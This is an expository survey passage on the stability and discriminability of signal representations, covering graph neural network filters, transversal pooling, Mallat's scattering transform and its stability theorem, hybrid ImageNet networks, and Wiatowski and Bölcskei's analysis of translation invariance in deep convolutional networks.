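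Every design must satisfy the margin inequality for signals that are small deformations of each other. For example, a recording of a single note sounds a semitone lower when slowed down by about 6%. If the task is to name the note, any representation with C = 1 places the two recordings within about 0.06‖f‖ of each other, even though their correct labels differ. The designer must accept either a larger C or a smaller margin.

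For other pairs of signals, the separation depends on the design of the representation. No deformation turns the intact bar into the broken one, because a deformed bar is still a single interval. A nonexpansive representation can separate them by up to 0.32. The single number ‖f‖ separates them by only 0.05, and this loss is due entirely to the choice of representation.

The 6 and the 9 are a less obvious case because a rotation turns one into the other. A 10° rotation has a gradient of 0.17, and 18 such rotations make 180°. The stability bounds for the single steps add up to about 3.1C‖f‖. With C = 1, this is more than the distance between two unrelated feature vectors of norm ‖f‖, so stability to small rotations still allows a representation to separate a 6 clearly from a 9, whereas full rotation invariance does not.

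### Stable filters on graphs

The choice of design matters most clearly for signals on graphs. A graph signal assigns a number to each node of a network, such as the power each station in an electricity grid produces. Like a convolutional network, a graph neural network alternates linear filters with pointwise non-linearities. Its filters are polynomials in a matrix S that records the strength of the connections between nodes. The eigenvalues λ of S act as frequencies, and a filter multiplies the signal's component with eigenvalue λ by a number h(λ), the filter's frequency response at λ.

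If every connection becomes 1% stronger, every eigenvalue grows by 1%, so large eigenvalues move furthest, like the high frequencies of a stretched signal. The filter's response h(λ) then changes by about 0.01 λh′(λ). To keep this change small for all eigenvalues, the filter must satisfy |λh′(λ)| ≤ C, so its response must flatten as λ grows. With C = 1, the responses at eigenvalues 1 and 11 may differ by as much as 1.67, but those at 100 and 110 by less than 0.1.

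Gama, Bruna and Ribeiro (2019), in *Stability Properties of Graph Neural Networks*, conclude that a linear graph filter can be stable or pick out features at high eigenvalues, but not both. Pfrommer, Gama and Ribeiro (2020), in *Discriminability of Single-Layer Graph Neural Networks*, quantify this trade-off. They choose a small slope ε and define a cutoff beyond which the filter's response is flatter than ε. The bound |h′(λ)| ≤ C/λ puts this cutoff at C/ε or lower. If ε = 0.01 and C = 1, the cutoff is at most 100. Halving C makes the filter more stable but lowers this limit to 50.

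Two signals are defined as indistinguishable if their difference lies entirely above the cutoff. This definition is strict, since a flat filter with a non-zero response still lets the difference through. However, the filter cannot respond to one high-eigenvalue component and ignore its neighbour. *Graph Neural Networks* (2020) lists the remaining options for a purely linear design: raise C, or work only with signals whose relevant information lies at low eigenvalues.

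A non-linearity can avoid this conflict because it creates new frequencies. For example, the signals cos(100x) + cos(103x) and cos(100x) + cos(107x) contain only high frequencies. Squaring the first produces, among other terms, the slow wave cos(3x), and squaring the second produces cos(7x). A stable filter can easily separate these slow waves, and a 1% stretch changes them very little. The modulus and the rectifier have a similar effect. *Stability of Graph Neural Networks to Relative Perturbations* (2019) explains the advantage of graph neural networks over linear filters by the non-linearity moving energy from high eigenvalues to low ones, where stable filters can use it.

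The recovery is only partial. Squaring cos(100x) or cos(107x) gives the constant 1/2 plus a fast wave, so the two squares have identical low-frequency parts. Pfrommer and colleagues show that a non-linearity does not help distinguish two signals if all filters are zero above the cutoff, since none of the high-frequency difference then reaches it. It also does not help if it scales the difference between the two filtered signals by the same factor at every node. They prove that if one filter is zero above the cutoff, a strictly increasing non-linearity preserves every distinction the linear filters could make. This theorem does not cover the ordinary rectifier because the rectifier is flat for negative values.

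Stability here concerns changes to the graph, while the signal's values stay attached to their nodes, so the margin inequality for two signals that are deformations of each other does not carry over directly. Whether a graph neural network can be both stable and discriminative also depends on how one measures the change to the graph. According to Gama and colleagues, it can be both when errors in the connections are measured relative to their strength. For absolute errors, with filters suited to them, a trade-off between stability and discriminability remains even with non-linearities.

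### Ignoring small rotations and keeping large ones

Whether a representation is too invariant depends on the task. Fichera and colleagues note that rotation invariance is inappropriate for recognizing digits, because a rotated 6 looks like a 9, but important for predicting a molecule's properties from an image that may show it at any angle.

*Transversal Pooling Neural Networks* (King, Mixon and colleagues, 2026) cites several earlier studies in which networks frequently performed worse when they became invariant too early. For example, a first layer that pools over all rotations records that there is an edge, but not its direction. Later layers then have to infer the angle between two strokes from positions alone. Many rotation-invariant networks therefore keep orientation through several layers and discard it only near the end.

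Transversal pooling discards only part of the orientation. In a typical version, the network compares the image with 12 copies of a template, rotated in steps of 30°. Pooling over all 12 responses would remove orientation. Transversal pooling instead divides them into four groups of three neighbouring angles and keeps the largest response in each group. A quarter turn of the image then shifts the four results cyclically, so later layers can still detect the turn. A small turn mostly reshuffles responses within the groups.

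King and colleagues prove that turning the image by an angle θ changes each pooled value by at most

2√π R² ‖ψ‖_L sin(|θ|/2) ‖f‖,

where R is the radius of the template and ‖ψ‖_L is the Lipschitz constant of its brightness. The bound for a turn of 30° is about a quarter of the bound for 180°. It does not depend on how many angles the network pools, however, and it also holds for the template responses before any pooling. The theorem therefore shows that pooling does no harm to stability, but it does not show that pooling improves it. It covers shifts, rotations and other affine maps, but not general deformations, and it gives no lower bound on the separation between images.

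The experiments test whether the remaining orientation information is useful. In one, networks had to decide whether an ellipse was closer to horizontal or vertical. A fully rotation-invariant network would score 50% however many examples it was trained on, because a quarter turn swaps the classes. The experiment compared transversal pooling, an ordinary convolutional network, and the same convolutional network also trained on rotated copies of each image.

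| Training images | Convolutional network | With rotated copies | Transversal pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 98.4% | 98.5% | 98.7% |
| 800 | 97.6% | 96.6% | 98.4% |
| 400 | 48.9% | 48.9% | 97.2% |
| 80 | 51.1% | 51.1% | 75.5% |

The rotated copies kept the label of the original, even though rotations of up to 60° moved some of them into the other class. This in effect taught the network an invariance that was wrong for the task. With 8,000 images this did no visible harm, so mislabelled examples appear to be much less damaging here than an invariance built into the architecture, which no amount of data could undo.

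The sharp drop at 400 images is weaker evidence about invariance than it seems. The convolutional networks' two low scores, 48.9% and 51.1%, add up to exactly 100%, which suggests that each network gave the same answer for every test image, so their training probably failed from the start.

King and colleagues also used satellite images to predict which tropical cyclones would intensify rapidly (winds strengthening by at least 30 knots within 24 hours). They rotated each image so that the storm moved in a fixed direction, which makes orientation informative. The network with transversal pooling detected 35% of the rapidly intensifying cases, compared with 25% for a convolutional network trained with rotated copies, and 31% of its alarms were correct, compared with 28%. The comparison didn't include a fully rotation-invariant network, so the gain may come from sharing templates across angles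 rather than from preserving information about larger rotations.

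## How the scattering transform combines stability with fine detail

Mallat's scattering transform alternates wavelet filters with the modulus and averages the results locally. It relies on the modulus, a non-linearity, to turn differences between high frequencies into slow waves. None of its weights are learned, so its stability follows from its design alone.

### Filters that widen with frequency

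A wavelet is a short burst of oscillation, ψ(x) = e^(iη·x) θ(x), where θ is a smooth bump. Its frequency response is a bell-shaped curve centred at η, and its integral is zero. Mallat makes a family of filters ψ_λ by squeezing ψ by powers of two and, for images, also rotating it. Squeezing by a factor of 2^j multiplies both the centre frequency and the width of the band by 2^j. The bands near frequency 1000 are therefore about a hundred times as wide as those near frequency 10.

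A 1% stretch moves high frequencies further than low ones, but always by the same small fraction of the local band. For example, take a filter with centre frequency λ and the response

e^(−(ω/λ − 1)² / (2 · 0.35²)),

a bell whose width is about a third of its centre frequency. Lowering ω by 1% changes this response by at most 0.024, whatever λ is.

An example is the wave of frequency 1000 under a bell-shaped envelope, whose Fourier modulus changed by 141% under a 1% stretch. A wavelet filter tuned near this frequency outputs roughly the same wave, multiplied by the filter's response. The stretch changes the output's envelope by about 0.9% of its norm and the height by at most 0.024, so both are stable. But the oscillation under the envelope still shifts by more than a wavelength, which makes the output itself as unstable as the signal.

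The wavelet family stops at a chosen scale 2^J because wavelets of lower frequency would be needlessly wide. A single averaging filter φ of width 2^J covers the remaining low frequencies. Mallat chooses the filters so that their squared responses add up to 1 at every frequency (the Littlewood–Paley condition), which makes the total energy of the outputs equal to the energy of the signal.

### Removing the oscillation

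Averaging the filter output would remove the oscillation, but the result would always be zero, because the integral of f ∗ ψ_λ is the integral of f times the integral of ψ_λ, and ψ_λ integrates to zero. Mallat notes that every translation-invariant quantity that depends linearly on f ∗ ψ_λ is zero. A non-linear operation M therefore has to come before the average.

M should be nonexpansive and commute with deformations, meaning that applying M before or after deforming a signal gives the same result. Only pointwise operations meet both requirements, so the new value at x depends only on the old value at x. If M must also preserve the magnitude of every value, the modulus, M h = |h|, gives the smoothest results. It commutes with deformations because removing the phase of each value has the same effect before or after the values move.

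The same construction with a different M gives the Fourier modulus. This M cancels the oscillation by multiplying f ∗ ψ_λ by a wave of the opposite frequency, and then by a constant phase factor computed from the whole signal. The average is then the Fourier modulus at the centre of the band, up to a constant. This M commutes with shifts but not with stretches. Mallat finds that its commutator with a stretch, the difference between applying M before and after the stretch, has norm 2 however small the stretch is. The modulus avoids this problem by removing the phase separately at each point. For the wave of frequency 1000, |f ∗ ψ_λ| is the envelope times the filter response, and the 1% stretch changes it by at most about 3% of ‖f‖.

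### Detail in the beats

The average of |f ∗ ψ_λ| measures how much of the signal lies in one band. At high frequencies the bands are wide, so this is a coarse description. Consider

f(x) = cos(1000x) + 0.2 cos(1030x),

and a wavelet filter that passes both frequencies with response 1. A wavelet of this kind passes only the positive-frequency half of each cosine, so

|f ∗ ψ_λ(x)| = ½ |1 + 0.2 e^(30ix)|.

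This function swings between 0.4 and 0.6 with frequency 30, the difference between the two original frequencies. In sound, we hear such swings as beats. The function's average is 0.505. If the weaker cosine has frequency 1120 instead of 1030, the beats are four times as fast, but the average is still 0.505, so the average cannot distinguish the two signals.

The scattering transform recovers the difference by applying the wavelets again, to |f ∗ ψ_λ|. A wavelet centred at frequency 30 removes the constant part and responds to the slower beats with modulus 0.05, but has almost no response to beats of frequency 120. The value 0.05 is proportional to the strength of the weaker cosine, so the second layer records both that cosine's strength and its distance in frequency from the stronger one. A 1% stretch moves the beats from 30 to 29.7, still well inside the wavelet's band.

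Some information is still lost. A weaker cosine at 970 produces beats of the same frequency as one at 1030, so the two layers' outputs for this band don't distinguish the two cases. Other bands may help, because their responses at 970 and 1030 differ slightly.

### The complete transform

Averaging the second layer again discards its fast variations, which a third layer can recover, and so on. A sequence of filters p = (λ₁, …, λ_m) is called a path, and m is its length. The transform computes

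U[p]f = | … ||f ∗ ψ_λ₁| ∗ ψ_λ₂| … ∗ ψ_λm|

and outputs the average S_J[p]f = U[p]f ∗ φ, over windows of width 2^J. The empty path gives the average of the signal itself. This is a convolutional network with fixed filters, in which every layer contributes features and no filter combines several maps.

Most paths carry little energy. The modulus moves energy to lower frequencies, so a second filter with a higher frequency than the first captures almost no energy. Using a cubic spline wavelet on a single sharp spike in one dimension, Mallat found more than 99.5% of the energy on paths whose frequencies decrease from layer to layer. Implementations compute only these paths. With three scales and eight orientations, an image has one feature map for the empty path, 3 · 8 = 24 for single filters and 3 · 8² = 192 for pairs of filters, or 217 in total.

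The scattering transform is nonexpansive, meaning that the features of two signals, taken together over all layers, are at most as far apart as the signals. The filters preserve the distance between two inputs, and the modulus cannot increase it. At each layer, the squared distance between the outputs plus the squared distance passed to the next layer is therefore at most the squared distance between the layer's inputs. Summing this inequality over the layers gives the bound.

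A similar account applies to energy, this time with equality. Each layer divides its energy between its averaged outputs and the next layer, so

‖f‖² = energy of the outputs of paths shorter than m + energy still in layer m.

The transform preserves the norm exactly when the last term goes to zero as m grows. Mallat proves that it does for wavelets that satisfy a further condition on the shape of their frequency response, which he calls admissibility. His example is a one-dimensional cubic spline wavelet. Each modulus moves some energy to lower frequencies, until the averaging filter collects it. Chua, Hirn and Little (2022), in *On Generalizations of the Nonwindowed Scattering Transform*, knew of no admissible wavelet in two or more dimensions, so the theorem had no known example for images. Mallat reports, however, that in image and audio applications the energy becomes negligible on paths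 longer than 3.

The features are not exactly translation invariant when the window is finite. For admissible wavelets, Mallat proves that the change caused by any fixed shift goes to zero as J grows. He also proves that increasing J never increases the distance between the features of two signals. A wider window therefore makes the features less sensitive to position, but it can also bring the features of signals from different classes closer together.

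### Mallat's stability theorem

Theorem 2.12 of *Group Invariant Scattering* bounds the effect of a deformation with ‖∇τ‖∞ ≤ 1/2:

‖S_J(L_τ f) − S_J(f)‖ ≤ C ‖Uf‖₁ K(τ),

K(τ) = 2^(−J)‖τ‖∞ + ‖∇τ‖∞ · max(log(‖Δτ‖∞/‖∇τ‖∞), 1) + ‖Hτ‖∞.

Here S_J(f) is the collection of all features, and ‖Δτ‖∞ is the largest difference between the displacements of any two points. The constant C does not depend on f, τ or J.

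The top of the slanted digit from the beginning moves two pixels, so a window 8 pixels wide makes the displacement term 2^(−J)‖τ‖∞ equal to 0.25. The gradient is 0.1 and the logarithm of 2/0.1 is about 3, so the gradient term is about 0.3. Widening the window to 32 pixels reduces the displacement term to about 0.06 but leaves the gradient term unchanged. The theorem gives no value for C, so these numbers show only the relative size of the two terms.

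Choosing a smaller unit of length reduces the second-derivative term in the bound, and the choice of unit is arbitrary. For example, the ripple τ(x) = 0.001 sin(100x) has gradient 0.1 and second derivative 10. In a unit 128 times smaller, the gradient is still 0.1, but the second derivative drops to 0.08. The wavelet family stays the same because 128 is a power of two. J increases by 7, but C does not depend on J, so it stays the same. The logarithm is still below 1, so the gradient and second-derivative terms together come to about 0.18 instead of 10.1. An even smaller unit would eventually increase the logarithm, but only slowly.

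For signals in a bounded region and a sufficiently wide window, Mallat turns the theorem into a bound proportional to ‖∇τ‖∞ + ‖Hτ‖∞, as his definition of stability requires. A representation that preserves the norm cannot improve on this proportional rate, because stretching a signal by a small proportion s changes its norm by at least ½ s‖f‖, and the features must change by at least as much.

### The mixed norm and the version for short paths

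The factor ‖Uf‖₁ is less harmless than the ‖f‖ in Mallat's definition. It adds up the norms of all the layers before averaging,

‖Uf‖₁ = ‖U₀f‖ + ‖U₁f‖ + ‖U₂f‖ + …,

where U_n f contains all the maps of layer n. The theorem assumes that this sum, called the mixed norm, is finite, an assumption to which Wiatowski and Bölcskei object. Energy that goes to zero does not guarantee it. If the norm of layer n fell only like 1/n, the energies would have a finite sum but the norms would not. Mallat observed exponential decay in experiments but did not determine for which signals the mixed norm is finite. In one dimension, Nicola and Trapasso show that a mild degree of smoothness is enough, under a condition on the filters.

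A network with finitely many layers does not have this problem. If it uses only paths shorter than m, Mallat's bound becomes

‖S_J(L_τ f) − S_J(f)‖ ≤ C m ‖f‖ K(τ).

The mixed norm now has m terms, and each is at most ‖f‖ because no layer has more energy than the one before. The theorem assumes a finite mixed norm for both bounds, but the proof of this one does not use that assumption. It establishes the main estimate for finitely many layers before letting m go to infinity. The proof does not use norm preservation either, so it still works even though no admissible wavelet is known for images. The bound holds for every signal of finite energy, with smooth, well-localised wavelets that satisfy the Littlewood–Paley condition.

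The stability bound weakens in proportion to m, the number of layers. Mallat uses m = 4 for images and sound because longer paths carry so little energy. For a network with a hundred layers, the bound would be 25 times weaker.

### Why the bound holds

The proof splits the change in the features into two parts:

S_J L_τ f − S_J f = (L_τ S_J f − S_J f) + (S_J L_τ f − L_τ S_J f).

The first bracket compares the features with a deformed copy of themselves. The features are averages over windows of width 2^J, so they vary slowly, and moving each point by at most ‖τ‖∞ changes them by at most a constant multiple of 2^(−J)‖τ‖∞.

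The second bracket is the commutator of the transform with the deformation, which is the difference between deforming the signal before the transform and deforming the features afterwards. The modulus commutes with deformations, so this difference comes entirely from the filters. Each layer introduces an error of at most ‖f‖ times the norm of the wavelet transform's commutator with the deformation, and later layers cannot magnify this error because they are nonexpansive. The total error over m layers is therefore at most m times that bound.

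It remains to show that the wavelet transform nearly commutes with a deformation. Near any point, a smooth deformation is a shift plus a slight linear distortion. Convolution commutes with the shift, and the distortion has about the same effect as slightly distorting the filter. For one filter, the error is therefore a multiple of ‖∇τ‖∞. But there are filters at infinitely many scales, and errors of this size could add up without limit.

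Mallat bounds the error separately for wide, narrow and intermediate wavelets. When the wavelets are very wide, differences in displacement are small compared with the wavelet, so the error they cause shrinks geometrically as the width grows. When the wavelets are very narrow, the deformation is almost linear across each one. The departure from linearity contributes an error proportional to ‖Hτ‖∞, which halves each time the wavelets halve in width. The linear part contributes an error of about ‖∇τ‖∞ at every scale, but these errors hardly overlap because each wavelet has integral zero, so their total stays bounded. For the intermediate widths, Mallat adds the errors from each scale. There are about log(‖Δτ‖∞/‖∇τ‖∞) such scales, which produces the logarithm in the bound.

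### How smooth the deformation must be

Theorem 2.12 requires τ to have two derivatives. Nicola and Trapasso found that slightly more than one is enough. Take τ(x) = 0.05|x|^1.5 near x = 0. Its gradient is continuous there, but its second derivative is infinite at 0, so Mallat's bound does not apply. Nicola and Trapasso replace ‖Hτ‖∞ with the smallest constant K for which

|∇τ(x) − ∇τ(y)| ≤ K |x − y|^α for all x and y,

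where α may be any number between 0 and 1. In the example, α = 0.5 works. Mathematicians call such deformations C^(1+α), so the result covers every smoothness class above C¹.

A stability bound cannot depend on the size of the displacements alone, or on anything weaker than the gradient of the displacement field τ. Nicola and Trapasso show this by taking a fixed signal and a fixed deformation on a line and shrinking both together by powers of two, keeping the signal's energy constant. The displacements go to zero, and so does every measure of their smoothness of order less than 1, but the features always change by at least the same positive amount, whatever the window width. The example is consistent with Mallat's theorem because the gradient of τ keeps its size as the displacements shrink.

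Exactly at the threshold, the question was still open in their paper. A deformation that stretches the left half of a picture by 1% and leaves the right half alone has a gradient that jumps in the middle. The natural conjecture, which does not depend on the unit of length, is

‖S_J(L_τ f) − S_J(f)‖ ≤ C (2^(−J)‖τ‖∞ + ‖∇τ‖∞) ‖f‖.

Nicola and Trapasso come close to it for signals with no frequencies above some limit R. For any ε > 0, they prove a bound whose gradient term has the extra factor (1 + 2^J R)^ε and whose displacement term has an extra logarithm. Their proof assumes an estimate of the mixed norm that is available in one dimension. A smaller ε slows the bound's growth with R but may increase C.

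### Averaging over random grids

Mallat's proof adds up errors across scales, and the logarithm counts those scales, but the proof does not settle whether the errors really accumulate. *Random Dyadic Shift Scattering* (Chung, 2026) answers this question for a related network on one-dimensional signals. The network divides the line into intervals of length 1, then into halves, quarters and so on. It computes the wavelet coefficient of f on each interval and uses it, with opposite signs, to weight two wavelets of half the length. It then takes the modulus, averages over all positions of the grid and blurs the result.

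For smooth wavelets, Chung proves a bound that contains ‖τ′‖∞ without a logarithm, plus terms in the second derivative and 2^(−J)‖τ‖∞, with a constant that does not depend on the number of scales. When a deformation shifts the neighbourhood of a point, the shift only exchanges one grid position for another, so averaging over positions removes its effect exactly. Averaging also limits each frequency's noticeable errors to a few scales.

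With a single grid, the errors can accumulate across scales. For a uniform stretch by a proportion s, Chung proves that the error in the filtering step is at least cσ√(J+1) − C's, where J + 1 is the number of scales and σ depends on the wavelet and on s. Numerically, σ is positive for the two smooth wavelets he tested, at three stretches each. But the growth is very slow. For a 10% stretch and the sym4 wavelet, σ is about 0.0065, so σ√(J+1) reaches 0.1 only after about 240 doublings of scale, while a recording of a million samples has about twenty. For practical signals, a single grid of smooth wavelets may therefore do almost as well as the average.

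The average matters more for the Haar wavelet, a step function equal to 1 on one half of an interval and −1 on the other. With a single grid, its error at one scale grows like √s, as it does for the bar with a moving edge. Averaging over grid positions makes the error proportional to s again. Chung proves this for a fixed number of scales, with a constant that grows with that number, and conjectures that a bound independent of the number of scales holds for general deformations. The constant for M layers is still up to M times the constant for one layer.

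### Classifying digits and photographs

Bruna and Mallat's digit experiments support the idea that built-in stability can replace training examples. With fewer than 5,000 training images from MNIST, their scattering features and affine-space classifier made fewer errors than convolutional networks that had learned all their filters. *Classification with Invariant Scattering Representations* (2011) reports that the best learned network made fewer errors than their method when both were trained on 60,000 images.

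With the full training set, replacing the flat-space classifier with a support vector machine, which can draw curved boundaries between classes, reduced the error rate of scattering features from 0.7% to 0.43%. This was better than the earlier results that Bruna and Mallat cite. In *Classification with Scattering Operators* (2010), adding a third layer brought little improvement, as expected, since little energy reaches it.

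These features suit digits and the CUReT textures well because most differences within a class are changes of position, shape or lighting. Photographs of objects are harder because two dogs may differ in breed, pose and background, and no small deformation turns one picture into the other. *Scaling the Scattering Transform* (2017) reports 82.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, using a support vector machine with scattering features that also handle rotations. A network that learned its features without labels reached 84.3%.

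The same paper tested hybrid networks on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Oyallon and his co-authors replaced the first layers of a residual network (ResNet) with a scattering transform and trained only the layers after it. The learned part received the 217 scattering maps for each of the three colours, at a resolution of 28 by 28. The accuracies below are the share of images for which the network's first choice was right.

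| Network | Accuracy | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.9% | 61 million |
| VGG-16 | 68.5% | 138 million |
| Scattering + ResNet-10 | 68.7% | 12.8 million |
| ResNet-18 | 68.9% | 11.7 million |
| ResNet-200 | 78.3% | 64.7 million |

The hybrid and ResNet-18 are the fairest comparison because they have similar numbers of parameters. They differ by only 0.2 percentage points, so the fixed layers barely reduced performance. ResNet-200 does nearly ten points better, but it is also far deeper and has five times as many parameters, so this gap doesn't show the effect of fixed filters. *Scattering Networks for Hybrid Representation Learning* (2018) concludes from such results that scattering loses no discriminative power and can replace the early layers of a network. But the comparison covers only one size of network, and *Efficient Hybrid Network* (2022) still reports a significant gap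 between hybrid and fully trained networks after several years of improvements.

### Few examples and unfamiliar data

Another possible advantage of fixed features is that they cannot adapt too closely to the training images. Fichera and colleagues tested this in 2026 on tasks that required predicting a number instead of a class, with test images from a different source than the training images. They fed scattering features to a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also estimates the uncertainty of its predictions. They compared this with Gaussian processes that used features from two families of large pretrained networks, ConvNeXt and DINOv2. They repeated each experiment with five random selections, using 1,000 training images and 250 test images each time.

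One task was to count the pixels that belong to cell nuclei in microscope images from another institution. Scattering had the lowest typical error, 392 pixels, compared with 447 for the larger DINOv2 model, 490 for the smallest ConvNeXt model and 635 for a trivial prediction. The advantage over the larger DINOv2 model was not statistically significant, but the scattering transform has no learned parameters, compared with 88 million in that model.

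The ranking was different on satellite images, where the models had to predict an index of household wealth in African countries absent from the training data. The error was 0.64 with scattering features and 0.53 with DINOv2 features, against 0.90 for a trivial prediction. Counting nuclei depends mostly on local texture and edges, which wavelets measure directly, whereas recognizing signs of wealth, such as types of roofs and roads, probably depends more on combinations of patterns that a network has to learn.

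### Preserved energy and accuracy

The classification results confirm that norm preservation is a poor measure of discriminability. Raw pixels preserve the norm perfectly, but their error rate on MNIST was six times that of scattering features with the same flat-space classifier. The two representations have nearly the same total energy, so scattering's advantage must come from how it distributes that energy.

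The learned layers of the hybrid networks receive only the scattering features, so they cannot recover anything the transform has lost. The features must therefore contain enough information for the networks' 68.7% accuracy on ImageNet. The learned layers need not preserve the norm, and they reduce 651 feature maps to a choice among 1,000 classes. They can combine features and discard differences that do not matter for the labels. A fixed transform cannot identify those differences, however much of the signal's energy it keeps.

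## How depth and pooling create translation invariance, and what reaches the deep layers

The scattering transform averages over a window of the same width 2^J in every layer. Most convolutional networks instead lose information about position gradually, because each pooling step lowers the resolution. Wiatowski and Bölcskei analysed this gradual loss for almost arbitrary filters, non-linearities and pooling, and proved that the deep features barely change when the input shifts. But their theorem also covers networks whose features are all zero, so we need to know how much of the signal reaches the features.

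### A network with almost arbitrary layers

Layer n convolves each incoming map with a collection of filters, which may be wavelets, random filters or the result of training. It applies a non-linearity M_n and a pooling operation P_n to each output, and then squeezes the map h that results by the pooling factor S_n ≥ 1:

h(x) becomes S_n^(d/2) h(S_n x),

where d is the dimension, 1 for sound and 2 for images. The factor in front keeps the energy constant. With S_n = 2, an object 20 units wide becomes 10 units wide, as it would on a pixel grid if the layer kept every second pixel. Squeezing a continuous signal loses nothing, however, whereas dropping pixels can garble fine detail.

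Each layer has its own filters, non-linearity and pooling, and contributes features. Convolving every map of layer n with an output filter χ_n gives that layer's features Φⁿ(f). Layer 0 is the signal itself, with the single feature map f ∗ χ₀. As in the scattering transform, each filter acts on only one map.

Three numbers describe a layer: the upper frame bound B_n of its filters and the Lipschitz constants L_n and R_n of the operations M_n and P_n. The filters' outputs, including that of the output filter, together have at most B_n times the energy of the input. M_n and P_n must also map the zero signal to itself. This rules out a rectifier with a positive bias, which would turn an empty image into a uniformly grey one with infinite energy.

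The admissibility condition is

max{B_n, B_n L_n² R_n²} ≤ 1 for every layer n.

The first term limits the energy sent to the features, and the second limits the energy passed to the next layer after the non-linearity and pooling. Together they ensure that a layer never outputs more energy than it receives. The same holds for the difference between two signals, so the network is nonexpansive.

Any collection of filters with a finite frame bound can meet the condition, because dividing the filters by √C divides B_n by C. If B_n = 100 and the other two constants are 1, dividing all filters by 10 is enough. Wiatowski and Bölcskei note that this rescaling does not affect their theorems, but it does change what the theorems imply for the original network. With a rectifier, the features of layer 5 shrink by a factor of a million, because they have passed through five filters and an output filter.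 Any bound on how much the rescaled features change is therefore a million times weaker for the original network.

For the rectifier, Wiatowski and Bölcskei use L_n = 2, which would require dividing the filters by another factor of two. They get this constant by allowing complex signals, rectifying the real and imaginary parts separately and adding the two errors. But rectification increases neither error, so the combined error does not grow, and L_n = 1 is sufficient. Using the larger constant would shrink the features of layer 10 by a factor of about 2,000.

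The theory does not cover max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each neighbourhood, but a version for sampled signals in *Discrete Deep Feature Extraction* (2016) covers it.

### How a shift shrinks

Write f_t for the signal f shifted by t. Wiatowski and Bölcskei's Theorem 1 assumes that M_n and P_n treat all positions alike, as pointwise non-linearities and averaging do. The filters, the non-linearity and P_n then shift their output by t whenever their input shifts by t. Squeezing reduces the shift, because h(S_n x − t) equals h(S_n(x − t/S_n)). In layer n, the features of f_t are therefore the features of f shifted by only

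t / (S₁ S₂ ⋯ S_n).

The second part of the theorem concerns how much the features change. It assumes that the output filters weaken high frequencies, with |χ̂_n(ω)| |ω| ≤ K for the same constant K in every layer. Here ω counts cycles per unit of length, which brings a factor 2π into the bound:

‖Φⁿ(f_t) − Φⁿ(f)‖ ≤ 2π|t| K ‖f‖ / (S₁ S₂ ⋯ S_n).

The proof bounds the change at each frequency separately. A shift by u changes the component at frequency ω by at most 2π|u||ω| times its size. The output filter multiplies this change by χ̂_n(ω), which leaves at most 2π|u|K times the size of the component. The maps of one layer together have at most the energy of f, so setting u to the reduced shift and summing the energy over all frequencies and maps gives the bound.

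For example, let every pooling factor be 2, let 2πK = 1 and shift the signal by 8 units. The bound is 4‖f‖ at layer 1, 2‖f‖ at layer 2, ‖f‖ at layer 3 and 0.25‖f‖ at layer 5. Every feature vector has norm at most ‖f‖, so any two differ by at most 2‖f‖, and the bound adds no information at the first two layers.

On a pixel grid, *Discrete Deep Feature Extraction* proves the rule for the reduced shift only for shifts that are multiples of the pooling factor. With pooling factors of 2, a shift of 8 pixels becomes 4, 2 and then 1 pixel in the first three layers. In layer 4 the shift would be half a pixel, so the rule no longer applies.

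### Averaging does the work

Squeezing a map does not make it less sensitive to shifts. The bar on [0, 1] changes by 45% when it moves by 0.1. Squeezing by a factor of 32 makes both the bar and its movement 32 times shorter, so the change is still 45%.

The invariance comes from the output filter, which keeps its width while the maps shrink. If it averages over 4 units, then at layer 5, after five poolings by 2, those 4 units cover 128 units of the original signal. An output filter 32 times as wide would have the same effect in a network without pooling. Wiatowski and Bölcskei's conclusion that pooling is necessary for invariance to grow with depth is true only if the output filters do not get wider from layer to layer.

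They call this kind of invariance vertical because it increases with depth. Mallat's invariance is horizontal because the features of all layers lose their dependence on position together as his window 2^J widens, however many layers there are.

A corollary measures how far the features are from moving with the signal:

‖Φⁿ(f_t) − (Φⁿ(f))_t‖ ≤ 2π|t| K ‖f‖ (1 − 1/(S₁ S₂ ⋯ S_n)).

Without pooling, every S_n is 1 and the bound is zero, so the features are exactly equivariant at any depth. With pooling factors of 2, a shift of 1 unit and 2πK = 1, the bound is 0.5‖f‖ at layer 1 and 0.97‖f‖ at layer 5. Shallow layers are therefore better for tasks such as marking the position of the eyes in a face.

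Wiatowski and Bölcskei's full feature vector contains the features of all layers, including layer 0, where no pooling has taken place. When the input shifts, the squared change in this vector is the sum of the squared changes in the individual layers, so adding deeper layers cannot make the vector less sensitive to shifts. To benefit from vertical invariance, a classifier has to give little weight to the shallow layers or leave them out.

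However, the deep layers may contain very little of the signal. The proof of Theorem 1 gives a sharper bound, with ‖f‖ replaced by √W_n(f), where W_n(f) is the total energy of the maps in layer n. If only 1% of the signal's energy reaches a layer, the bound is ten times smaller, but the features also have at most a tenth of the norm of f. Deep features may therefore change little just because they are small.

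### Signals that leave no trace

Theorem 1 needs only the upper frame bound, so it holds even if every filter in the network is zero, in which case the features are zero too. An obvious remedy is to require a lower bound as well, so that the filters of each layer together keep at least a fixed share A_n > 0 of the energy they receive. Filters that satisfy both bounds form a frame.

A frame in every layer is still not enough. Wiatowski, Grohs and Bölcskei (2017), in *Energy Propagation in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, give a counterexample that uses the modulus, no pooling and filters that preserve energy exactly in each layer. One filter g₀ passes all frequencies up to 1 unchanged, so the output filter and all other filters must be zero there. In one dimension, we can take the signal

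f(x) = (sin(πx) / (πx))²,

which contains only frequencies up to 1 and is never negative. The filter g₀ leaves it unchanged, and so does the modulus. The signal therefore travels from layer to layer intact, and the output filter never picks up any of it. No layer loses energy, but all the features are zero.

The null set of Φ is the set of signals whose features are all zero, and it is trivial if it contains only the zero signal. A linear classifier gives every signal in the null set the same score, whatever its weights are, so if the null set is not trivial, training cannot make the classifier distinguish these signals.

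For non-linear maps, a trivial null set is a much weaker property than injectivity, although the two are equivalent for linear maps. For example, an image f of a thin bright line with dark fringes on both sides can be chosen to have no frequencies in the range that the output filter passes. Its photographic negative −f then has the same features, because both images give zero in layer 0 and the modulus removes the sign from layer 1 on. The network may therefore preserve the energy of every signal and still produce the same features for a bright line and a dark one.

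### When the features keep all the energy

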